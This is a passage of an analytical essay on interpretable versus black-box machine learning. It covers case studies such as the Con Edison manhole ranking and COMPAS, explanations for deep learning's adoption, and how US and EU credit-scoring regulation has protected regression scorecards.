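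Rudin's work on New York's power grid had a similar problem with its records. With the utility Con Edison, her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire, explode or smoke. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) reports that dispatchers had written "service box" in at least 38 ways, and that the first attempt to match cables to manholes succeeded for only about half of the cable records.

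Some errors would have made a model look more accurate than it was. Manholes with a high share of neutral cables, which carry no current, had often had serious events. But the records showed only the present layout, and crews often added neutral cables during repairs after an event. The cables were therefore a sign of past trouble and did not necessarily predict more. In other parts of the project, some models made perfect predictions because timing errors made the consequences of a failure appear to come before it.

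The team mainly used weighted sums of named features, and it built a tool that showed engineers why a manhole ranked where it did. Before that, studying a single manhole had taken days. Rudin recalls that the engineers' comments on the models helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. In the interview with Scallan, she goes further, saying that her first black box "was a disaster" and that the simple models became far more accurate. She had earlier said that algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data, and the two statements are consistent only if most of the gain came from better data.

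The finished ranking was useful. In a blind test on 2009 events in the Bronx, the tenth of the 27,212 manholes ranked riskiest included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event. But no second team worked through the same records with only a black box, so it is unclear how much of this success came from readability.

Builders can also infer too much from an interpretable model. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained GAMs with different algorithms on ten datasets. The most accurate ones performed about equally well but had different curves. On the Broward County arrest records, one GAM showed no racial bias, while a slightly less accurate one showed a strong effect of race. A longer stay in custody made no difference to the predicted risk of re-arrest in one GAM but raised it steeply in another.

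Each curve correctly describes its own model. The models can differ because their features overlap, so a GAM that doesn't use race may recover much of the same information from a feature such as zip code. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that the data, or even the predictions, are free of racial bias. Rudin accepts the general point and told Scallan that analysts should judge a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set.

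The choice of GAM also affects how errors are distributed across groups. Chang and colleagues compared the standard EBM with a sparser version that concentrates on the most useful features. On income records from the 1994 US census, the sparser model's loss was 5 per cent higher overall, but 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". On the Broward records, its loss was 0.5 per cent higher overall and 6 per cent higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them. Its loss was lower for the 11 Native Americans.

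Whether an interpretable model exposes bad data also depends on its algorithm. In one set of intensive care records, someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this test for healthier patients, so the EBM's risk curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which reveals the error. A GAM built from smooth curves blurred the drop and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs such as EBMs partly for this reason, though one of them, Caruana, helped develop these models.

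Finding faults before deployment is still the benefit of interpretability with the best practical support. That support comes from case histories in which experts had time to study the model and knew the field well enough to recognise an absurd result.

### Catching mistakes in use

A doctor or loan officer who uses a finished model has much less time. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readability helps such users. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight features. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

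The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers invented one test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000, which made it far too high. People who saw the weights could have worked this out, but in the first two experiments they corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box.

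People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, which was the one clear benefit of seeing the weights. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were. People who used the readable eight-feature model, which put the most information on the screen, made the worst estimates of ordinary apartments in both experiments.

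Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the readable versions disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among those who didn't see it, the people shown the model's weights did worse again. There was no significant difference among those who saw the warning, which a developer could also add to a black box.

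The participants were laypeople who earned a flat $1.00 to $2.50 regardless of how accurate their estimates were, so a doctor who uses the same risk score every day might do better. Seeing the model's weights hindered participants when they priced apartments, but it helped the researchers find a fault. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms.

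Newer research gives little reason to expect more from readability when people use a model. In the 2025 study of bicycle hire, Rosenberger and colleagues divided 108 people into two groups and adapted the EBMs to individual users in one group. Both groups reported that they understood the models well, and adapting the models did not significantly improve the insights people drew from them. The experiment did not test whether anyone could catch a bad forecast. Reported confidence is a poor substitute for such a test, because participants in the first apartment experiment expressed more confidence in the readable two-feature model but did not follow it more closely. Rosenberger and colleagues also cite two meta-studies, from 2022 and 2024, which concluded that when people's performance on tasks improved, explanations were not the cause.

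### Contesting a decision

A defendant or loan applicant has a narrower task than a doctor, because they need to check only one prediction, and they have a strong reason to do it carefully. Often the first thing to check is whether the inputs are right. COMPAS, the secret risk tool, uses more than 130 inputs, and Rudin reports that typing errors in them have sometimes determined bail decisions. If each input has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form is

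1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

Rudin says only that more than half of the forms would contain an error. For the rule list, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, the same calculation gives an error in 3 per cent of forms.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the short list. If careless typists make most of the errors, the errors cluster on fewer forms. Many mistakes in a 130-item form would also barely change the score, whereas a single mistake in the short list, such as entering four priors instead of three, can change the prediction from "no arrest" to "arrest". The lower error rate also comes from having few inputs, not from readability, since an EBM with 130 features would have the same problem as COMPAS. Readability does let the defendant see that the number of priors decided the case and ask the court to check it.

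People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this factor is missing. A judge who assumes that the score already covers it may give it too little weight, and a defence lawyer who cannot see the formula will find it hard to correct the mistake.

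The owner of a black box could offer a post-hoc explanation instead, but it may lead a defendant to challenge the wrong thing. Suppose a black box predicts arrest for everyone with more than three priors and ignores race. Suppose also that 80 per cent of one racial group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group have that many priors. The explanation "this model predicts arrest for members of the first group" then agrees with the black box for 80 per cent of people. A defendant who relied on this explanation would object to the use of race and might overlook a miscounted prior that had decided the case.

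Rudin believes that ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She thinks COMPAS may use only features that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Anyone with access to the tool could investigate by changing only a person's recorded race and seeing whether the score changed, but the secrecy of COMPAS makes this test difficult for outsiders.

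Explanations can also be too incomplete to be useful. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, so they did not show why the network would assign one label rather than the other.

The case for readable models in disputes therefore rests mostly on logic. People can challenge a rule more precisely when they know what it is, but none of these examples measures how often they would succeed. If the rule list flags a 19-year-old man because of his age and sex, and every input is correct, he can argue only that the rule is unfair.

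### Guaranteeing behaviour

Some properties of a readable model can be established without a user study because they follow from its form. Under the three-rule list, a person over 23 with no more than three priors is never predicted to be arrested. In the pneumonia GAM, the age curve ranges from about −0.25 to 0.35, so apart from the two-feature terms, age can multiply the odds of death by at most e^0.6, or about 1.8. The additive lending model from the FICO competition has a similar guarantee about late payments.

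Such guarantees cover only the model's output. If doctors redraw the asthma curve, they can be certain that asthma will raise the score, but not that the new score is correct or that a colleague will act on it. The guarantees also don't require a fully readable model. Rudin counts models whose output must rise with a given feature as only lightly constrained, and builders can impose this rule on boosted trees that are otherwise opaque. A model can also keep its additive form after it grows too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built a GAM with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

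The philosopher Alex John London questioned whether medicine needs this kind of understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still cannot fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because trials have shown that the drugs help patients. London concluded that medical AI should likewise have to be shown to be accurate and reliable for a specific use, and that demanding explanations could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose less accurate models.

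The pneumonia case supports part of this argument. A clinical trial could have shown that the network's advice harmed asthmatics, which a test on old records could not. But the researchers rejected the networks because they were planning a trial and did not want to endanger its patients. A trial that found fewer deaths overall might also have missed harm to a small group, such as pregnant women. And while aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, a model trained on one hospital's records partly reflects how that hospital's doctors treat patients, so the results of a successful trial there may not hold at a hospital that treats asthmatics differently.

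## Why did deep learning win adoption anyway?

Interpretable models were often nearly as accurate as black boxes on tabular data and made some faults easier to find, so their small share of the attention needs explaining. Deep learning won most of the research effort, most of the new money, and the market for general-purpose tools such as chatbots. It did not take over every decision based on tabular data, and some lenders and hospitals never stopped using scorecards.

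According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025. Nearly half of private funding went to generative AI, which uses large neural networks to produce text, images and other content. Generative AI reached 53 per cent adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 70 per cent of surveyed organisations now use it in at least one business function. The figure for AI in general is 88 per cent, but this doesn't show whether a bank approves its loans with a neural network or a regression.

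Researchers have offered several explanations for deep learning's success. One way to test each explanation is to ask whether it explains why people would choose a black box over an equally accurate readable model on tabular data. If it doesn't, it may still explain deep learning's success elsewhere, but not the neglect of readable models on tabular data.

### Images and language

The simplest explanation is that deep learning solved problems that no readable model could solve comparably well. The turning point was AlexNet, a neural network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. In 2012, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up's.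 The network had 60 million parameters, too many for anyone to read.

Deep learning next spread to language tasks, where its lead over interpretable models was even larger. No rule list or additive model can translate a letter or answer a question about it, and a gap this wide is enough to explain why deep learning was adopted there.

Where the two kinds of model perform equally well on tabular data, this explanation gives no direct reason to prefer the black box. But AlexNet's success with images may have led researchers to assume that a network would also win on tables such as loan records. Rudin writes that machine-learning researchers did not understand until recently that noisy and non-noisy problems behave differently. In her own work she had hoped a better algorithm would make a large difference, and she found it "heartbreaking" that all the sophisticated methods performed alike on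 noisy data.

Even advocates of readable models encouraged this assumption. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, Caruana wrote that the most accurate models usually are not very intelligible, and that the most intelligible ones, such as logistic regression, small trees and decision lists, usually are less accurate. He went on to present a case study in favour of intelligibility. According to Rudin, the belief that readable models are less accurate has led many researchers not to attempt one.

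### Less work for experts

Before AlexNet, vision researchers designed many features by hand, such as detectors for edges and corners. A deep network learns features from data, with early layers coming to respond to simple patterns and later layers combining these into larger ones. A team with enough labelled photographs can therefore train a network to recognize chairs without first working out which visual features distinguish them.

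The columns of a table already have meaningful names, so deep learning saves less of this work there. An expert still has to choose cut-offs, handle missing values and decide what a readable model should look like in that field. Rudin concedes that with clean and complete data, a black box is much easier to build than a readable model. This explanation therefore predicts that when the two are equally accurate, builders will choose the black box because it takes less work.

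On the FICO credit data, the neural network predicted much better once people had divided the features into intervals, so it had not found an equally good representation by itself. This suggests that a team that skipped the expert work would have saved time but ended up with a worse model, whether it was a neural network or an interpretable one.

Learned features can also be the wrong ones. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. Such a model can fail when a hospital buys new equipment. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably true for society as a whole, but the builder pays the analyst immediately, while the harm from a flawed model comes later and usually falls on someone else.

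### One model for many tasks

A bank's scorecard cannot estimate the risk of a stroke, so each new problem needs its own readable model and its own experts. A large language model can handle thousands of tasks after one very expensive training run. If that run costs F, adapting the model to a task costs c, and the model serves n tasks, then

cost per task = F/n + c.

Suppose that training a general model costs $100 million and adapting it to each task costs $10,000, while building a separate readable model for each task takes $200,000 of expert time. For 100 tasks, the general model costs $1.01 million per task and is a poor choice. For 10,000 tasks, it costs $20,000 per task, a tenth of the price of the readable models. These numbers are invented, but real spending also depends on reaching many users. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according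 to Stanford HAI.

Improvements spread in the same way. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton's point that whatever one copy of a digital model learns can be shared with all its copies. By contrast, when doctors correct the asthma curve in a pneumonia model, only the hospitals that use that model benefit. Improvements to readable models spread mainly through software, as when a faster algorithm for optimal trees becomes available to everyone.

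Shared development costs could lead people to choose a black box over an equally good readable model, but they hardly applied to tabular data until tabular foundation models arrived. They therefore do little to explain why people neglected readable models before 2025, though they may matter more from now on. The saving is also smaller in high-stakes work, because a hospital should test any model on its own patients, and the test costs about the same whoever built the model.

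### Hardware, software and training

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning, which struggled for decades until suitable hardware and software became available.

Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s. Backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a network, dates from 1963, and others reinvented it twice. But training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and ordinary processors did this badly because they work mostly in sequence and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, perform many simple operations at once. Researchers began to use them for neural networks in the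 2000s, which made deeper networks practical. In Hooker's comparison, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

The advantage then reinforced itself. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have customers. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were intended to fix some weaknesses in how standard networks process images. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could similarly hold back text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

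Such chips probably speed up the search for an optimal tree or rule list less than they speed up a neural network, because the search repeatedly decides which branches to discard, and each decision changes the work that remains. But slow hardware cannot explain much of why interpretable models were neglected for ordinary tabular data. In Billa and colleagues' tests, every interpretable method completed its final training within five minutes on one processor core, so a bank could have trained an EBM without a special chip.

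From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research tried to write down human knowledge as readable if-then rules, and Hooker notes that the field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited this approach very well. Neural-network researchers had no comparable tools until the 1990s. The rules still lost, so good software cannot keep a method in use if it performs badly. Hooker acknowledges that her thesis is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different machines.

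When an interpretable model and a black box predict equally well, the software and training available to analysts probably decide which one they use. When Rudin wrote her 2018 essay, the standard toolkits offered little for building interpretable models, and universities were teaching researchers deep learning instead. She traces part of the problem to the two cultures of statistical modelling that Breiman described. The data modellers often didn't check how well their simple formulas predicted, the algorithmic modellers didn't mind complexity, and neither group was trying to build models that were both readable and accurate.

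The field's early customers didn't ask for interpretable models. Rudin told AIhub that machine learning developed around uses such as advertising and labelling pictures of dogs on Facebook, where an occasional mistake matters little. Black boxes were fine for those purposes, and researchers kept using them when they moved into medicine and criminal justice.

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) also explains the outcome by computation, but holds that the methods that won deserved to. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Researchers are tempted to build human knowledge into their systems because they assume a fixed amount of computing power. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, computing becomes so much cheaper that a more general method overtakes theirs.

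This lesson has limits on noisy tables, because no amount of computing can recover information the table does not record, such as a job loss. It is also unclear whether the lesson favours opaque models over readable ones. RiskSLIM and the optimal-tree algorithms use large amounts of search to choose the points and splits that people used to choose by hand or by rough rules. They too are general methods that use computation, although their output has to be short.

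Tabular foundation models fit Sutton's argument better, because their lead on small tables comes from a great deal of computing and they contain little knowledge of medicine or credit. Someone who accepts the argument might choose a black box even when the two kinds of model perform equally well today, because they expect the black box to improve faster. That may be a strong reason for an investor, but it is a weak one for a hospital that needs one model for one task this year.

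### Selling a secret formula

A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if its model were simple enough for customers to copy. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which courts license at a high price. The three-rule list that matched it is free, but she sees no clear way to make money from it. She wrote that the justice system was still moving towards proprietary models despite evidence that simple ones predict re-arrest equally well.

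Her other example is BreezoMeter, a company whose air-quality predictions Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. Its model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer. Because BreezoMeter's model was proprietary, outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin adds that the company might not have developed its technology at all if the law had required it to publish its models, so secrecy may also help fund useful inventions.

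She sees a conflict of responsibility in this arrangement. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She compares the company to the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. As a remedy, she suggests paying the developer of a readable model a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public.

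Sellers reasonably defend secrecy by arguing that people would manipulate a formula they could read. Rudin answers that this mostly happens when the formula measures the wrong thing. If a credit score measures creditworthiness well, people raise it by becoming safer borrowers. Her answer works for paying debts on time but less well for fraud detection, where a criminal who knows the cut-off can stay just below it.

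A company that profits from secrecy has a reason to sell a black box even if it is no more accurate than an interpretable model. But the company could just as easily sell a simple scoring system and keep it secret, so secrecy gives it no reason to prefer a complex model. Black boxes also didn't need sellers to spread. Boosted trees became the standard method for tabular data as free software, and Christoph Molnar observes in Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) that there was never an "xgboost startup".

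That may be changing. Molnar lists eight companies in five countries that work on tabular foundation models, in addition to Microsoft, Amazon and SAP. These companies can pretrain a network for a particular industry and charge for its use. Prior Labs lets anyone try the weights of its RealTabPFN model or use them for research, but charges for commercial use. Molnar worries that a field used to sharing its software will become more closed. He recommends TabICL v2, which is fully open source, so a black box of this kind can still be free.

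### What the public wants

Companies would have had less success with opaque models if the public had rejected them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an AI system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", for twenty uses. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Two larger samples, chosen to represent the American and British populations, gave average ratings of about 3.7.

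People still cared about explanations when the system was accurate. In another study, participants rated how much explainability mattered to them for systems that were right between 60 and 90 per cent of the time. The average rating was slightly lower for the more accurate systems, but it never fell below 3.72.

Nussberger and colleagues asked participants to trade accuracy against explainability using a slider, with a completely accurate but unexplainable system at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. On average, participants moved it towards accuracy, and they moved it further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, as with vaccines in a shortage. Other participants, who did not have to make this trade-off, had cared most about explanations under the same conditions.

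The preference for accuracy over interpretability was modest. In both slider studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, and in the larger one, with 1,344 people, stakes and scarcity made very little difference. The choice also favored accuracy, because a system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy to participants in terms of mistakes, which may have made it sound more important.

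*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain that considered more realistic options. Each jury's 18 members spent five days comparing three systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. They preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in the two scenarios outside healthcare they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy.

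People who want both accuracy and interpretability should still choose the readable model when it is as accurate as the black box. The public's preferences harm readable models only if people believe they must trade accuracy for interpretability, and both experiments presented that trade-off as a fact.

Post-hoc explanation weakened the remaining demand for readable models because it seemed to offer buyers both accuracy and some account of each decision. A company that had already built a black box could add explanations to it, which was much cheaper than starting again. Most explanation methods use the same gradient calculations that train neural networks, so they avoid the hard searches needed to build rule lists and scoring systems.

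Explanations do sometimes help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared radiologists who saw only a model's predictions with others who also saw explanations. Those who saw explanations performed better overall. They followed 82.1 per cent of the model's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 per cent for the other group, but overruled only 50.8 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7 per cent. The explanations apparently made radiologists more willing to accept the model's advice, whether or not it was right. This willingness is useful when the model is usually right, and it also makes the model easier to sell.

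*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts the critics' point that such explanations only approximate what a black box does. It argues that they can still improve a doctor's practical understanding of the system, make doctor and machine more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision. It presents them as one useful tool among several, not as a solution to opacity. This argument may convince a hospital that already owns a black box. It is a weaker argument for buying one when an equally accurate readable model exists, because that model needs no approximate explanation.

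### The case against requiring interpretability

Some leading researchers thought the demand for interpretability was mistaken. In 2017, a symposium at the machine-learning conference NIPS held a debate on whether interpretability is necessary (NIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued against the need for it, and Caruana argued in favour.

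LeCun's case rested on testing and, like London's, on the example of aspirin. Regulators approve a drug after staged trials that begin with animals and stop if too many patients are harmed, and LeCun argued that an AI system could earn trust in the same way. Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* reports that years later he still saw the answer more in testing and clinical trials than in explainability, and said the problem is usually "more about acceptability than explainability". Nabla sells AI to doctors, so it has an interest in this position.

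Caruana replied with the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk, and LeCun granted that testing requires care. Their positions are closer than the debate made them appear, since a staged trial could have caught that error. But trials are slow and expensive, and few lenders or courts run one before they adopt a score, so most go without the testing that LeCun offered as an alternative to interpretability.

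LeCun made a similar argument in another dispute at the same conference, about how little theory there was behind deep learning. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that engineers have almost always built things before anyone understood them in theory. Researchers who think this way will reward a network that works, even if no one can explain it yet.

Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, went further in 2018, saying that regulators would be making a serious mistake if they insisted on explanations from AI systems, because people cannot explain most of what they do either. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he gave the example of a writer who is halfway through a sentence when a suitable next word comes to mind. The writer has no idea why, but can afterwards make up a story that contains some truth but is "definitely not the whole story". Hinton thinks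 that neural networks work in much the same way, so we should judge them by their performance, as we judge people.

Rudin could accept most of this. She also thinks explanations made up after a decision are unreliable, which is her main objection to explaining black boxes. But Hinton would stop demanding explanations, while Rudin would use a model that doesn't need a separate one. Hinton has the better argument for choosing the next word in a sentence, because no readable formula comes close to a black box's accuracy. For a loan application with 23 named features, a readable formula is about as accurate, so the lender doesn't have to rely on anyone's intuition. Banks write lending rules partly because loan officers' hunches are hard to check.

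### Two cases that separate the causes

Most of these causes acted on deep learning at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Boosted trees and COMPAS are useful comparisons because each lacked several of deep learning's supposed advantages and still did well against readable models.

Boosted trees had no equivalent of AlexNet's victory. They run well on ordinary processors, they must be retrained for every table, and no start-up grew up around selling them. Yet Molnar describes them as having been "solidly on the throne" for tables until foundation models arrived. Spectacular image results, special chips, shared costs and commercial secrecy cannot explain that dominance. The remaining explanations are that boosted trees need little expert work, analysts know them well, and they are often slightly more accurate. But an EBM is also free and fairly easy to train, and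 on noisy yes-or-no outcomes it usually loses very little AUC. Boosted trees' lead over EBMs in adoption therefore probably owes a good deal to habit and to the belief that readable models must be less accurate.

COMPAS is almost the reverse case. It contains no neural network and was no more accurate than a list of three rules, but a company backed it, and it came as part of software the justice system already used. The rule list came with a research paper and free code. Even if the list had been more accurate, a court that wanted to use it would still have had to find someone to install it, check it on local records and answer for its mistakes.

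## Where did interpretable models keep their place, and what protected them?

Interpretable models in banks, insurers and hospitals had an advantage over the rule list for predicting re-arrest, because staff already knew how to run them and regulators knew how to check them. Keeping such models instead of switching to black boxes sacrificed little accuracy, but that alone seldom protected them.

### How much each kind of model is used

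The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms. Gradient-boosted trees made up 32 per cent of all reported uses of AI, and transformers came second with 10 per cent. Random forests and decision trees were close behind, and the rest included linear models and older neural networks.

These shares probably understate the use of readable models, because the firms reported only what they regard as AI. A bank that has used a logistic scorecard for thirty years may think of it as ordinary statistics and leave it out. The survey also counts every use equally, whether it is a chatbot for staff or a mortgage score, and firms rated 62 per cent of their uses as having little impact on the business.

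Figures from the European Central Bank (ECB) suggest how much such a count can miss. In 2025 its supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten were about 67 per cent of the large banks that reported using AI for credit scoring, which implies a total of only about 15 of the roughly 110 banks under the ECB's direct supervision. The same calculation gives about 38 banks using AI for fraud detection. Most large euro-area banks therefore seem to score borrowers without anything they call AI, presumably with regression scorecards and expert judgement.

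*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks used mainly tree-based models for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly for fraud detection. None used generative AI to score borrowers. Many kept their older scoring tools running beside the new models, partly because the older tools were easier to explain.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for banks in the EU, counts regression as AI. Its *Special topic* on AI reports that most EU banks use regression, decision trees, language processing and neural networks. A headline figure for "AI adoption" is therefore little help in telling which models make the decisions.

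Evidence from outside finance is older. In a 2020 survey by Kaggle, a website for data scientists, more than 80 per cent of working data scientists said they used linear or logistic regression, and about 60 per cent said they used gradient boosting. Respondents could name several methods, so the answers show which tools they know but not which models they deployed.

### Consumer credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history from 1976 showing that Congress wanted refused applicants to learn, for example, that the problem was a recent job change or too much debt. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot simply tell applicants that they fell short of its qualifying score.

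The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official interpretation of the rule. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The interpretation also offers a method for finding the reasons, which suits a scorecard very well. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 185:

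| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 40 | none |
| Total | 130 | 190 | |

The letter to this applicant would list late payments first, then the share of credit limits in use, then the length of credit history. The lender may instead compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, which can change the order. So even a scorecard has no single correct list of reasons, but anyone can check the subtraction that produced a given list.

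A lender that uses boosted trees has no points to subtract, so it usually calculates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could enter the model. In the Bank of England survey, 64 per cent of the firms that use AI used this method. Suppose a model refuses only people who are close to their credit limits and also have a short credit history. Shapley values could attribute the refusal equally to the two features, and the letter to the applicant would name both without explaining that fixing either one would have been enough.

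Regulation B allows this loss of detail. According to the CFPB, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Lenders can meet the duty to give reasons more cheaply and with more certainty by using scorecards, but a black box that can produce a defensible list of factors may also comply.

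Recent changes have weakened the pressure on lenders to give reasons for their decisions, but have not removed their duty to do so. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on giving reasons when complex algorithms make the decision. The agency withdrew it in May 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, notes that the agency withdrew 67 documents in the same notice without disputing what any of them said.

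The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul*, from the law firm Husch Blackwell, lists three major changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the test under which a lender could be liable for a policy that unintentionally harmed a protected group. Lenders had examined their models partly to find such effects, so they now have one less legal reason to want an interpretable model.

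Banks must also satisfy supervisors that their models work. The main American guidance on this was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter, until the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

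The guidance still gives simple models a modest advantage because it treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of models that are complex or important. It also says independent experts should be able to challenge a model's design, which is easier when they can read the model. But the guidance does not require readability. It lists "interpretability measures" as one possible check, along with comparing the model to others, and it does not cover generative AI.

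European rules protect regression more strongly in the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against bad loans. The EBA's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023) found that most institutions with such models used forms of regression, and that few used random forests or other machine learning. It attributed this partly to doubts that machine learning could meet the regulatory requirements. Banks used machine learning more when deciding whom to lend to, where those requirements do not apply directly.

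The protection partly extends to lending, because EU law requires a bank's capital models to play an essential role in approving credit. In the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB describes capital models and credit-scoring models as closely linked, and adds that its own guide exempts regression models from the stricter expectations it applies to complex capital models. A bank that scores applicants with boosted trees and calculates capital with regression must therefore maintain and reconcile two systems.

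In the opinion, the ECB also asked EU lawmakers to exclude linear and logistic regression for credit scoring from the "high-risk" category of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It argued that these models are inherently interpretable, that supervisors already examine them closely, and that the category's extra duties would add cost without reducing risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) instead classify a system by its intended use, so an AI system that scores people for mortgages is high-risk because the score can shut them out of housing or other essential services. The Commission and the ECB disagree about the source of the danger. The ECB is right that a regression is easier to inspect, but a readable score can also discriminate or rely on a wrong entry in a credit file. The act may not cover such models, though.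 Singh and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that it was unclear whether logistic regression counted as AI.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems put into service before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that starts using a black-box model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the new duties for years.

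The law does not protect interpretable models equally at every lender. *Fintech and traditional banks* (Cometa) contrasts banks that use logistic scorecards with financial technology firms that use tree ensembles and neural networks and explain them afterwards. The source is a set of conference slides without figures, but the contrast suggests that existing staff, systems and supervision matter as well as the law.

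Equal accuracy also protected interpretable models. On the FICO data, a regression with well-prepared features matched boosted trees. The banks in the ECB workshops reported better predictions from their AI models, but Singh and colleagues note that it is still hard to put a financial value on the benefits. A bank that can't show what a small gain is worth has little reason to replace a scorecard that its supervisors already accept.

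### Insurance pricing

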